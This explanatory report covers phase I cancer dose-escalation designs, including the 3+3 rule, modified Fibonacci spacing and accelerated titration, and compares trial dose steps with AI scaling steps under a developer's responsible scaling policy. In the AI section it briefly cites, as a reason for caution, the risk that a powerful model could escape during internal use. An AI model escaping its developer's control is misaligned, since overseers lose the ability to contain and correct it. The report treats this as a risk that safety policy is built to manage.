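# Dose-escalation designs in clinical trials and the size of AI scaling steps

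## What a dose-escalation trial decides, and the matching decision in AI training

A phase I cancer trial is usually the first study in which doctors give a new cancer drug to people. Because they don't yet know how much a person can tolerate, they start a few patients on a low dose, watch for side effects, and then decide what dose to give the next few. The US National Cancer Institute describes the aim, in its dictionary entry *phase 1 clinical trial*, as finding the highest dose that does not cause harmful side effects. Oncologists use a looser standard. They accept that some patients will react badly even at the right dose, and much of the statistics of these trials concerns how many.

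Dose-escalation trials are small. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed 256 trials from 2020 to 2022 and found that 57 percent enrolled at least 20 patients. In 99 percent of the trials, ten patients or fewer had a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose. Investigators normally fix a short list of doses in advance. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 197 earlier trials that found a median of five dose levels, with a range from two to twelve.

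New drugs for other diseases usually go first to healthy volunteers. Cancer drugs are often too toxic for that, so they go first to cancer patients whom the standard treatments have failed (Saxena, Rubens and colleagues, 2022, *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*). These patients may benefit from the drug, though most do not. An analysis of 465 trial protocols, cited in *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, found that 18 percent of patients responded to treatment in the last ten years it covered, twice the share of two decades earlier. Fewer than 1 percent died of the treatment.

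### Toxicity, target and curve

Investigators count dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), which are side effects defined before the trial as severe enough to count against raising the dose. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, describe a DLT as a serious adverse event that impairs a patient's usual activities and needs treatment. In practice, this usually means grade 3 or above on a standard scale that runs from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). Investigators record only whether each patient had a DLT, mostly during the first cycle of treatment so that they can decide the next dose without a long wait. This leaves out toxicity that appears late and milder side effects that add up over time. Jaki and colleagues note that both carry information about safety, and that the designs in use when they wrote ignored them.

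The dose-toxicity curve shows the probability of a DLT at each dose. Nobody knows its shape when the trial starts, but investigators normally assume that the probability rises with the dose. They then choose a target toxicity rate, the share of patients with a DLT that they are willing to accept. Wheeler and colleagues give the usual range as 20 to 35 percent, with some trials going as high as 40 percent. The choice depends on the disease, the other treatments available, the patients' fitness and the side effects the investigators expect.

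The maximum tolerated dose, or MTD, is the highest dose whose chance of a DLT is acceptable. Written with θ for the target rate, it is the dose that satisfies

P(DLT | dose = MTD) = θ.

A set of five doses will rarely include one whose DLT rate is exactly θ, so designs that use a statistical model take the MTD to be the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to θ. The oldest and most common design, the 3+3 rule, has no explicit θ, so investigators who use it can end up with an "MTD" whose true toxicity is far from what they would have called acceptable.

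Trials accept the harsh-sounding target of one patient in four because oncologists have long assumed that a drug's effect on the tumour grows with its toxicity, especially for the older drugs that kill cells directly. If so, the highest dose that patients can tolerate is also the most likely to help them.

Investigators treat patients in cohorts, often of three people, and give everyone in a cohort the same dose. After each cohort, they decide whether to raise the dose a level, treat more patients at the same level, lower the dose, or stop the trial. Cohorts of one would make better use of each result, according to Wheeler and colleagues, but larger cohorts finish the trial sooner. Regulators can require doctors to observe the first patient in a cohort before dosing the others. Wheeler and colleagues connect that caution with two phase I disasters outside cancer medicine, the trials of TeGenero's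 TGN1412 and Bial's BIA 10-2474.

### Too slow and too fast

To see what can go wrong, suppose a drug comes in five doses and the target toxicity rate is 25 percent. The second column of the table gives the true DLT rates, which the investigators do not know. The last two columns are calculated from those rates for a cohort of three patients.

| Dose | True chance of a DLT | Chance that none of 3 patients has a DLT | Chance that 2 or 3 of them do |
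|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 3% | 91% | under 1% |
| 20 mg | 8% | 78% | 2% |
| 33 mg | 15% | 61% | 6% |
| 50 mg (the MTD) | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| 70 mg | 45% | 17% | 43% |

If a cautious team starts at 10 mg and treats three patients at each dose level, nine people receive a dose below the MTD before anyone receives 50 mg. With six patients per level, the number is eighteen, which is most of the patients in a trial of about 25. These patients are seriously ill and joined partly in the hope of a response. Escalation assumes that higher doses work better, and on that assumption they got less than the drug could offer.

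A hurried team treats one patient at 10 mg, sees nothing alarming and jumps to 70 mg. Nearly half the patients at that dose will have a DLT, so among six patients the team should expect two or three DLTs, compared with one or two at 50 mg. Treating patients above the MTD is called overshoot, and preventing it is the main reason for having a dose ladder.

Both errors are hard to avoid because a cohort of three patients gives little information about a dose's toxicity. At 70 mg, there is a 17 percent chance that none of the three has a DLT and the dose looks safe. At 50 mg, the correct dose, there is a 16 percent chance that two or more have one and the dose looks too toxic. Jaki and colleagues make the same point with confidence intervals. When one patient in three has a DLT, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is 0.8 to 90.6 percent. After two DLTs in six patients, it is still 4.3 to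 77.7 percent. Investigators therefore have to choose the next dose while knowing very little about the present one, and trial designs differ mainly in how they make up for the missing information.

Either mistake can also affect phase II, where doctors test whether the drug works, because they use the dose chosen in phase I. A good drug may seem ineffective at 20 mg or intolerable at 70 mg.

Investigators tend to start cautiously. Li and colleagues found that 96 percent of the trials began at the lowest dose, and that about half of the escalation trials ended without reaching an MTD. Ending without one may mean that patients tolerated the drug well at every dose worth giving, or that the planned doses did not go high enough. Jaki and colleagues point out that if all the planned doses are below the target, investigators cannot tell whether they ever reached a dose that has any effect. The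 lowest dose was already too toxic in only 2.3 percent of trials.

Statisticians use three families of design to choose the next dose from a trial's results. Rule-based designs, such as 3+3, apply a fixed rule to the number of DLTs at the current dose. Model-based designs, such as the continual reassessment method and escalation with overdose control, fit a dose-toxicity curve to all the results so far and choose the next dose from it. Model-assisted designs, such as the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), use a statistical model before the trial to produce a table of decisions, which investigators look up during the trial. To compare designs, statisticians simulate thousands of trials on invented drugs like the one above and record each design's operating characteristics: how often it picks the right dose, how many patients it overdoses or underdoses, and how long the trial takes.

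### How much to scale before the next check

Companies that build large AI models also move up in steps towards a limit they cannot see clearly. They make models more capable largely by scaling, which means training each one with more computation. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Larger models gain abilities that smaller ones lacked, some of which could do serious harm, so developers test for them along the way. Developers decide how much to scale before the next check, much as trial investigators choose the next dose.

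Raw computation is a poor measure of the step because developers also find better ways to train. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that one number covers the total scale-up. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, defined it in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment about when the company would add safeguards or pause. There it meant roughly the compute that a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines growth in effective compute more exactly. It has grown by a factor of K when the model's performance on the relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have if the developer had multiplied the baseline model's training compute by K. In that version, Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and kept the right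 to replace the metric.

The two sources of growth multiply:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold increase in effective compute. Forethought, using estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, put the actual pace at the start of 2025 at about 12 times a year, from four times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient.

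A scaling step is the factor by which effective compute grows between consecutive safety evaluations or training runs. Anthropic's 2023 policy set it at 4x. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a developer following that rule would test at intervals of just under seven months, while a developer using 70-fold steps would go about 20 months between tests.

The limit in the AI case is a danger threshold, the capability level at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are required. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the term "Capability Threshold" for a level, named in advance, at which existing safeguards no longer keep risk at its earlier level and the company has to strengthen them. One threshold in the 2026 version is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to replace all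 of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A developer may pass a danger threshold once the matching safeguards are in place, so overshoot in AI means training past it before they are ready. Anthropic warned in 2023 that it might "overshoot" a threshold it had meant to stop short of, because developers train models in discrete sizes and thorough tests take time.

Both errors of the cancer trial have counterparts in AI training. Very small steps make a developer stop often for slow and expensive evaluations, which delays any benefits of the next model, while very large steps can let a model pass a threshold between two checks. Anthropic's 2025 policy also provided for counterparts to all four answers. The company could continue scaling, limit further training to less than the usual 4x when a model was just under a threshold, replace a model with a less capable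 one, or pause training.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Pausing release is a weaker measure than pausing training, and since 2023 the company has counted merely possessing a powerful model as a risk, because someone could steal it or it could escape during internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the danger depends on what developers do, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

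| Cancer trial | AI training |
|---|---|
| Dose of the drug | Effective compute |
| Step from one dose to the next | Scaling step |
| DLT in a patient | Harmful capability or behaviour found in testing |
| MTD | Danger threshold |
| Cohort | Evaluation round |

The analogy in the table still has to be tested. Anthropic loosely modeled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels, the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Those rules don't specify how large a step to take. Dose-finding designs do, but each relies on particular facts about drugs and patients, beginning with toxicity rising with dose.

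## Setting the size of each dose step: modified Fibonacci spacing and accelerated titration

Investigators set a trial's dose levels by choosing a starting dose and the size of each increase. These choices largely determine how many patients receive too little of the drug before the trial nears the MTD.

### The starting dose

To set the starting dose, toxicologists find the dose that kills 10 percent of mice (the LD10) and convert it to a human dose by body surface area. According to Rubinstein and Simon, in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*, this is roughly equal to the human MTD. Investigators start at a tenth of the converted dose, or at a third of the LD10 in beagle dogs if that is lower. They use a second species because mouse data alone failed to predict a safe human dose for about a fifth of roughly 90 drugs. In a trial of DMXAA, a drug that attacks the blood vessels of tumours, the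 first patients received 6 mg per square metre, a tenth of the mouse LD10 (*Clinical aspects of a phase I trial of 5,6-dimethylxanthenone-4-acetic acid (DMXAA)*).

Companies now often base the starting dose on severe toxicity in animals instead of death. According to *From preclinical toxicology to clinical safety*, in the trade publication pharmaphorum, the usual starting dose for small-molecule drugs is about a tenth of the dose that causes severe toxicity in 10 percent of animals. For biological drugs, it is about a sixth of the highest dose that does not cause severe toxicity.

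### The modified Fibonacci ladder

If the mouse data are right, the MTD is about ten times the starting dose. To get there, most investigators have used increments that shrink as the dose rises. Rubinstein and Simon trace this practice to Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute. Schneiderman argued in *Mouse to Man* (1967) that statisticians should give "starting rules" as much attention as the rules for stopping a trial.

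In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it, and the increase from one number to the next soon settles at about 61 percent. The modified version used in trials raises the dose by 100, 67, 50 and 40 percent, then by 33 percent at every later step. The table compares this schedule, starting from a dose of 1 unit, with constant doubling.

| Dose level | Modified Fibonacci increment | Modified Fibonacci dose | Dose with constant doubling |
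|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 67% | 3.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 40% | 7 | 16 |
| 6 | 33% | 9.3 | 32 |
| 7 | 33% | 12.4 | |
| 8 | 33% | 16.5 | |
| 9 | 33% | 22 | |

The modified Fibonacci ladder takes eight steps to pass 20 units, and doubling takes five. With three patients per level, 24 people receive doses below 20 units on the Fibonacci ladder, compared with 15 on the doubling ladder. If the MTD is exactly 20 units, however, the first dose above it is 22 units on the Fibonacci ladder and 32 on the doubling ladder, which is 60 percent above the MTD.

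The steps shrink because investigators expect the early doses to be far below the MTD, where a large step is safe, and want smaller steps as they get closer. But very small steps are of little use. Simon, Freidlin and colleagues (1997), in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology*, note that patients vary so much that investigators can seldom identify the right dose more precisely than to within 40 percent.

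The schedule's weakness is that its steps shrink as the trial goes on, whether or not anyone has had a side effect. People clear the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin from the blood much faster than mice do, and their MTD is five times what the mouse data predict. A trial starting at the usual tenth of the predicted dose would therefore have to raise the dose 50-fold to reach the MTD. That takes eleven modified Fibonacci steps, most of them increases of only 33 percent, with 33 patients treated on the way. All the phase I trials at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston from 1991 to 1993 used standard designs, and 23 percent of patients received less than half the dose that their trial eventually identified as the MTD.

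In practice, "modified Fibonacci" refers to many dose sequences. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, extracted the doses from 81 trials that reported using the sequence. Even their textbook version differs from the one above, because it omits the 40 percent step. At the fifth dose level, the median dose was 5.3 times the starting dose, but individual trials ranged from 1.2 to 33 times. Penel and Kramar recommend that investigators list their doses instead of using the term.

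Of the 81 trials Penel and Kramar counted, 58 reached a fifth dose level, 32 a seventh and only 13 a ninth, where the dose in the table passes 20 units. Most trials therefore stopped before the long run of 33 percent steps became a serious drawback. However, all 81 were published in five leading journals, and they warn that such journals favour trials with positive results.

### Accelerated titration

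Simon and colleagues proposed using side effects to decide when to shrink the dose steps. They also wanted to treat fewer patients at the low doses. Their designs use the grades of toxicity below a DLT, counting grades 0 and 1 as none or mild and grade 2 as moderate. They also separate grade 3 DLTs from those of grade 4 or above, which they call unacceptable.

They tested a conventional design, which they called design 1, against three accelerated ones. Design 4, the most cautious of the two that double the dose, works as follows:

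1. Treat one patient at the starting dose.
2. Give the next patient twice the dose. (Simon and colleagues space the doses 40 percent apart, so this means moving up two levels.)
3. If a patient has no more than mild side effects in one course of treatment, raise that patient's own dose for the next course too.
4. Stop doubling after the first DLT, or after the second case of moderate toxicity, in any patient's treatment.
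5. Add two patients at the dose that triggered the switch, and continue with ordinary cohorts of three to six patients and single steps of 40 percent.

The switch happens only after a second moderate side effect because doctors often cannot tell whether a moderate symptom in a very ill patient comes from the drug or the disease. Design 3 is the same except that only side effects in a patient's first course count. Design 2 also uses only first-course side effects, and it raises the dose by 40 percent at a time instead of doubling it. Design 1 treats three to six patients per level throughout and never raises an individual patient's dose.

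Simon and colleagues give a simulated example of design 4. The first six patients started at levels 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and the sixth had the second moderate side effect. Level 11 was 29 times the starting dose. Design 1 would have needed at least 30 patients to get through the first ten levels. The trial ended after 26 patients with a recommended dose at level 14, about 80 times the starting dose.

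#### How the designs performed

To compare the designs fairly, Simon and colleagues needed to know what would have happened to patients at doses they never received. They took data from 20 phase I trials of nine drugs and fitted this model to each trial:

y = log(d + αD) + β + ε

In this model, y is the severity of a patient's worst side effect in a course of treatment, d is the dose in that course and D is the total dose from earlier courses. α measures how much toxicity accumulates, β is the patient's sensitivity and ε is variation from one course to the next. Three cut-off values of y separate mild, moderate, dose-limiting and unacceptable toxicity. Using the parameters from each real trial, they simulated 1,000 trials of each design, assuming every patient stayed for three courses.

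| Average per trial | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 39.9 | 24.4 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| Patients with no more than mild toxicity | 23.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Patients with grade 3 as their worst | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Patients with grade 4 as their worst | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Share of patients with grade 3 or 4 | 18% | 38% | 53% | 45% |

Simon and colleagues count patients with no more than mild toxicity as undertreated. Compared with design 1, design 4 spares about 18 patients per trial from undertreatment and causes about two more severe toxicities. Design 3 spares one more patient than design 4 but causes nearly four more severe toxicities than design 1, so Simon and colleagues saw no real advantage in it. All four designs were about equally good at finding the MTD.

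The last row matters most to a person deciding whether to join. The chance of severe toxicity rises from 18 to 45 percent under design 4, largely because the trial no longer includes the many patients who received very low doses. Whether the added risk is worth taking depends on whether a higher dose gives a better chance of a response.

Most of the benefit comes from treating one patient at a time at low doses. When Simon and colleagues removed the rule that raises a patient's own dose, design 4 still left only 7.0 patients undertreated, and grade 4 cases fell to 2.8. Larger steps mainly save time. The two doubling designs needed clearly fewer cohorts than design 1, though design 2 needed slightly more because it sometimes went too high and had to come back down.

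### What large early steps depend on

Any plan that begins with large steps, in a drug trial or in AI scaling, needs to start far below the level that causes harm and to have a warning that comes early enough to act on. The model's estimates for the 20 trials show how much the starting margin and the timing of the warning can vary.

Simon and colleagues report how many 40 percent steps separated each trial's starting dose from the dose at which an average patient had an even chance of at least moderate toxicity. That dose was a median of about 9 times the starting dose, close to what the tenfold rule for starting doses would suggest, but it ranged from about 3 to about 500 times. In the trial at the low end, two doublings would have exceeded it. In the trial at the high end, modified Fibonacci spacing would have taken 19 steps to reach it.

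The gap between the doses that cause moderate and dose-limiting toxicity matters just as much, because moderate side effects are the warning. In the median trial, the dose had to rise about 2.4-fold to take an average patient from moderate to dose-limiting toxicity, which leaves room for a doubling. In seven of the 20 trials, the gap was smaller than a doubling, so one step could take a patient from mild side effects past moderate ones to dose-limiting toxicity. In one trial of the drug 9-aminocamptothecin, the gap was only 18 percent. The accelerated designs did worst in three trials with very narrow gaps, where they added more than three grade 4 cases per trial.

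In *Accelerated Titration Designs*, Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein (2006) recommend one patient per dose level and large steps when doctors know the drug's chemical class well, patients' bodies handle the drug similarly, and the likely side effects are reversible and easy to monitor. They advise smaller steps if toxicity rises steeply with dose, if it could be irreversible or fatal, or if animals died for unexplained reasons.

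Dancey and colleagues also looked at 36 published trials, with 911 patients, that had used the designs. During the accelerated phase, only four trials exceeded the dose they later recommended for phase II, and one patient died of toxicity. Over the full trials, 13 patients (1.4 percent) died of toxicity, compared with about 0.5 percent in a review of phase I cancer trials in general. Dancey and colleagues acknowledge that acceleration may have contributed to overdoses and deaths after the accelerated phase ended. Investigators had also mostly chosen drugs they expected to be safe, so the low overshoot during acceleration may not carry over to less familiar drugs.

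The median trial in this group used six dose levels, and its highest dose was 16 times its lowest. Covering that range takes four doublings or seven modified Fibonacci steps. A later trial of mebendazole for brain tumours planned four doublings, from 100 to 1,600 mg three times a day, with one patient at each dose (*Reverse swing‐M, phase 1 study of repurposing mebendazole in recurrent high‐grade glioma*). The investigators went no higher because the top dose already required 48 tablets a day.

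Real trials have not shown the savings that the simulations predicted. Penel, Isambert and colleagues (2009), in *"Classical 3 + 3 design" versus "accelerated titration designs"*, compared the two approaches in 270 trials. Accelerated trials treated 46 percent of their patients below the dose recommended for phase II, against 56 percent with 3+3, but they enrolled as many patients and took as long. They also explored more dose levels, a median of seven against five. Dancey and colleagues suggest that the gain is lost because investigators who plan to accelerate often start at a much lower dose and so have further to escalate.

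The distance to the MTD also determines whether raising the dose within the same patient is worthwhile. *Comparing intrapatient dose escalation to other dose-finding designs* (2021) simulated a first stage of intrapatient escalation followed by 3+3. When the MTD was the highest planned dose, this combination found it more often and with fewer patients than the other designs. When the MTD was below the highest planned dose, more patients received doses above the MTD, and more trials recommended a dose that was too high.

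An alternative is to base the step size on an estimate of how far the current dose is from a harmful one. In the 1980s, Jerry Collins and colleagues found that the toxicity of many cancer drugs depends more on the concentration in the blood over time than on the dose. They proposed comparing this exposure in the first patients with that of mice at the LD10. Under one version of their rule, the first increase multiplies the dose by the square root of the ratio of mouse to patient exposure. If the patients have a sixteenth of the mouse exposure, the dose rises fourfold, and later increases follow the Fibonacci steps.

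Collins and colleagues estimated from past trials that this would cut patient numbers by 20 to 50 percent. But results in mice do not always predict results in patients. Patients converted the drug I-Dox into a toxic substance that mice did not produce, and this substance reached ten times the original drug's concentration in their blood. Investigators also disliked having to measure blood levels during the trial, and the method fell out of regular use.

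### Adding a dose during the trial

Large steps can leave a gap around the MTD, with one dose well below the target toxicity rate and the next well above it. In the designs of Simon and colleagues, dose levels are 40 percent apart and a doubling skips one of them, so investigators can return to the skipped level. If the planned doses are farther apart, they have to add one, usually by amending the protocol as problems arise. *A Novel Method for Inserting Dose Levels Mid‐Trial* (George, Wadsworth and Mozgunov, 2026) proposes a formal rule for doing this in trials that combine two drugs.

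After each cohort, the method updates the probability that each combination's DLT rate is below the target. It then calculates the probability of each possible boundary between the combinations below the target and those above it. If a dose were close to the target, it would be unclear which side it was on. So if one boundary becomes very probable, there is probably no dose near the target, and the investigators add one halfway between the doses on either side of the boundary.

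Suppose one drug is tested at two doses and the target DLT rate is 30 percent. None of six patients has a DLT at 16 units, and four of six have one at 32 units. If every DLT rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 92 percent chance that the rate at 16 units is below the target and a 97 percent chance that the rate at 32 units is above it. Toxicity rises with dose, so the method rules out the case where 16 units is too toxic and 32 is not. The probability that the target dose lies between the two is then 89 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, the investigators would add a dose of 24 units.

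George and colleagues don't allow adding doses early in a trial, when there is too little data, or near the end, when too few patients remain to test a new dose. In their simulations, trials using the method were on average more likely to choose a combination close to the target, without recommending overly weak or toxic doses more often. Chu and colleagues had earlier proposed a method for single drugs, but their simulations showed only how often trials chose the added doses, not whether those doses were acceptably safe.

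The new method can only add doses between existing ones. George and colleagues rule out adding doses above the highest planned one because of the risk to patients, so the method cannot help a trial whose planned doses are all below the MTD.

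## The 3+3 rule

Most cancer trials still use the 3+3 rule to decide whether to move to the next dose. The rule requires only a count of the DLTs at the current dose.

### The rule step by step

1. Treat three patients at the current dose and watch them through the first cycle of treatment.
2. If none of them has a DLT, move up one dose and start again at step 1.
3. If one of them has a DLT, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up if none of the new patients has a DLT, and stop if any of them does.
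4. If two or three of the first three have a DLT, stop.
5. After stopping, name the dose below as the MTD.

Many investigators check the next lower dose before they name it the MTD. In Rubinstein and Simon's version, six patients must have received the MTD, and no more than one of them may have had a DLT. If only three have received it, the investigators treat three more, and if two or more of the six have a DLT, they go down another level.

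The invented drug from the start of the report has doses of 10, 20, 33, 50 and 70 mg and a true MTD of 50 mg. Suppose none of the first three patients has a DLT at 10 mg. At 20 mg one patient in three has one, so the investigators treat three more, see no further DLTs and move up. At 33 mg none of three patients has a DLT. At 50 mg one of the first three has a DLT and so does one of the next three, so escalation stops. The investigators go back to 33 mg, treat three more patients and see one DLT. They name 33 mg as the MTD after treating 21 patients. This is one level below the true MTD, although the result at 50 mg was not unusual. The true DLT rate at that dose is 25 percent, and at that rate six patients have one or two DLTs more often than not.

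Nobody derived the rule from a statistical argument. Jaki and colleagues trace its earliest written source to a clinical pharmacology course held in Brussels in May 1972. Storer (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials*, gave the version that statisticians usually cite, which he labelled "traditional". He called the development of the standard design "largely ad hoc" and noted that researchers almost never analysed the data further after a trial stopped.

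Investigators at that time did not agree on which dose to take into phase II. Some chose the dose at which the trial stopped, and others chose the dose below it. In one of Storer's examples, where toxicity rises steeply, 40 percent of trials stopped at a dose that causes DLTs in half of patients. Investigators who chose the stopping dose would have taken that dose into phase II.

### The chance of moving up

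Let p be the true chance of a DLT at the current dose. Investigators can move up in two ways. Either none of the first three patients has a DLT, which has probability (1 − p)³, or exactly one does and none of the next three does. The chance of exactly one in three is 3p(1 − p)², and the chance of none in the next three is (1 − p)³, so this second route has probability 3p(1 − p)⁵. Adding the two gives

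P(move up) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

| True DLT rate at the dose | Chance of moving up | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 9% |
| 20% | 71% | 29% |
| 30% | 49% | 51% |
| 40% | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 83% |
| 60% | 8% | 92% |

The upper rows show how often a trial stops too early. A DLT rate of 10 percent is well below any usual target, yet one trial in eleven stops at a dose with that rate. If five doses in a row all have a DLT rate of 10 percent, 39 percent of trials stop before clearing the fifth. Closely spaced doses therefore slow a trial and also make it more likely to stop too early, because each extra level below the MTD is another chance to stop through bad luck.

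The lower rows show how often a trial escalates past a dose that is too toxic. If a dose harms half of the patients, the trial escalates about one time in six, and the next three people receive a higher dose. If it harms 40 percent, which is still above most targets, the trial escalates almost one time in three.

How often either mistake happens in a whole trial depends on the doses the investigators chose. For the invented drug, multiplying the chances at successive doses gives the following results, which leave out the extra check at the dose below.

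| Dose | True DLT rate | Chance of moving up from it | Chance that the trial ends by naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| 20 mg | 8% | 94% | 17% |
| 33 mg | 15% | 81% | 30% |
| 50 mg (the MTD) | 25% | 60% | 35% |
| 70 mg | 45% | 23% | 11% |

The 11 percent of trials that name 70 mg pass every dose level, and the remaining 1 percent stop at the lowest dose without naming any. Only about a third of trials find the right dose, and more than half end below it. Even so, 45 percent of trials treat at least three patients at 70 mg before they finish. The extra check can only lower the named dose further.

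### Other numbers than three

The 3+3 rule belongs to a family that statisticians call A+B designs. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2016), in *AplusB*, a paper about a free web program for studying such designs, define a member of the family by five whole numbers:

- A is the size of the first cohort at a dose.
- B is the size of the second cohort, if the investigators need one.
- C and D are the smallest and largest number of DLTs in the first cohort that lead to a second one.
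- E is the largest number of DLTs among all A + B patients that still allows a move up.

The 3+3 rule is {3, 3, 1, 1, 1}. If X is the number of DLTs in the first cohort and Y the number in the second, the chance of moving up from a dose is

P(X < C) + the sum, for k from C to D, of P(X = k) × P(Y ≤ E − k).

Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander also define a design's tipping point, the DLT rate at which escalating and not escalating are equally likely. For 3+3 it is 29.7 percent. A 2+4 design that tolerates two DLTs in six patients has a tipping point of 44.8 percent, so it will often escalate past doses at which a 3+3 trial would stop. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) uses "2+4" for a different rule, which tolerates only one DLT in six patients and has a tipping point of about 35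 percent by the same calculation.

### How little three patients prove

If none of the three patients given a dose has a DLT, the investigators consider it safe enough to move to the next dose. But the 95 percent upper bound on the DLT rate is then 63 percent, because (1 − p)³, the chance of seeing no DLTs in three patients when the true rate is p, is 5 percent at p = 0.63. With no DLTs in six patients, the bound is 39 percent, which is still above the highest rate that most trials would accept.

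Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander report higher limits, 71 and 46 percent, because they use two-sided intervals, which leave only 2.5 percent in the upper tail. Their interval for one DLT in six patients is 0.4 to 64 percent. In the simple version of the rule, when a trial identifies an MTD, either none of three patients or one of six has had a DLT at that dose. Both results are compatible with a dose that causes DLTs in most patients.

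Bad results are also weak evidence. According to Rubinstein and Simon, two DLTs in three patients allow 90 percent confidence only that the true DLT rate is above 20 percent, and many trials accept a higher rate than that.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a dose has a DLT rate below 25 percent, investigators would need 11 patients in a row without a DLT. For a rate below 10 percent they would need 29, which is more than many phase I trials enrol.

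These bounds leave out the results at lower doses, which are also evidence because toxicity normally rises with dose. But Storer's calculations suggest that even pooling all the results gives an imprecise estimate in a trial of this size. He simulated a different design, with 24 patients after a short first stage, and fitted a curve to all the data from each trial. With one standard method, a typical 95 percent interval for the MTD ran from a dose with a true DLT rate of 17 percent to one with a rate of 79 percent. A better rule than 3+3 can use patients more efficiently, but a trial of two dozen people will leave a lot of doubt about the MTD under any rule.

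### What is wrong with the rule

The rule has no target toxicity rate, so a team willing to accept DLTs in 35 percent of patients follows the same steps as a team willing to accept 20 percent, and would choose the same dose from the same results. Storer defined the MTD as the dose that causes DLTs in a third of patients, because that seemed closest to what trial protocols intended, but pointed out that the rule does not make trials stop near that dose or any other particular dose.

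The dose the 3+3 rule selects usually has a true DLT rate below one third. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander worked through a ladder with true DLT rates of 5, 10, 33 and 60 percent. An investigator aiming for one third would want the third dose, but the rule selects the second, with a rate of 10 percent, in half of the trials. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues put the rule's implicit target at about 20 percent, or 17 percent with the extra check at the dose below. These figures are averages over particular curves and change with the ladder, which is a serious drawback for a trial that is supposed to measure something.

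The rule also discards information from lower doses. O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, call it "memoryless". For example, two trials might each have just treated three patients at 50 mg and seen one DLT. At lower doses, none of the twelve patients in the first trial had a DLT, while three of the eighteen in the second did. The second drug looks more dangerous, but investigators in both trials do the same thing next.

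Storer tried to recover the lost information by fitting a curve to all the results after the trial ended, but the 3+3 data usually could not support a fit. The fit gave a usable answer in only 31 percent of simulated trials on the steep curve and 47 percent on a more typical one. Fitting fails when, for example, every DLT happened at the highest dose tested, because then the data cannot show how quickly toxicity rises. A 3+3 trial often produces this pattern, since it stops soon after the DLTs begin.

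Finally, a 3+3 trial cannot return to a higher dose after leaving it. Once two patients at 50 mg have had DLTs, the investigators will not try 50 mg again, however good the results at 33 mg. Storer compared the rule with "up-and-down" designs, adapted from work in the 1960s, that do allow a return. In one of them, investigators treat three patients at a time and raise the dose after no DLTs, repeat it after one and lower it after two or three, until they reach a sample size fixed in advance. A trial that leaves 50 mg because of bad luck can therefore return to it a few patients later.

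Storer proposed alternatives to the 3+3 rule, some with a faster first stage that treated one patient per dose until the first dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). This was eight years before Simon and colleagues published accelerated titration. Several of his designs were nearly as cautious as 3+3, measured by the share of patients treated at doses that would cause a DLT in more than half of patients. This weakens the argument that investigators must accept the rule's faults in exchange for safety.

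### The case for the rule

A doctor can explain the 3+3 rule to a patient in a minute, and an ethics committee can check every possible decision before the trial starts. There is no computer program to trust and no model to set up wrongly. Jaki and colleagues advise against the rule on statistical grounds, but they grant that it is the simplest design to explain and that doctors can run it without a statistician. A small hospital that doesn't have one can therefore run a trial.

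The 3+3 rule assumes that toxicity rises with dose, but investigators do not have to guess the shape of the curve. Saxena and colleagues add that treating three patients at every dose shows how much people differ in absorbing and clearing the drug, which a design that moves quickly through the low doses would not reveal.

Defenders have also questioned the comparisons in which 3+3 performs poorly. *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* (2008) points out that simulations usually fix every dose in advance, while investigators giving a drug to people for the first time often prefer to fix only the starting dose and choose each later increase after seeing the side effects so far. Such a team uses more than the DLT count and can shrink the next step after a worrying cohort. The objection applies to results for whole dose ladders, including the one for the invented drug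 above, but not to the formula for moving up, which depends only on the true DLT rate at the current dose, or to the bounds on what three patients can show.

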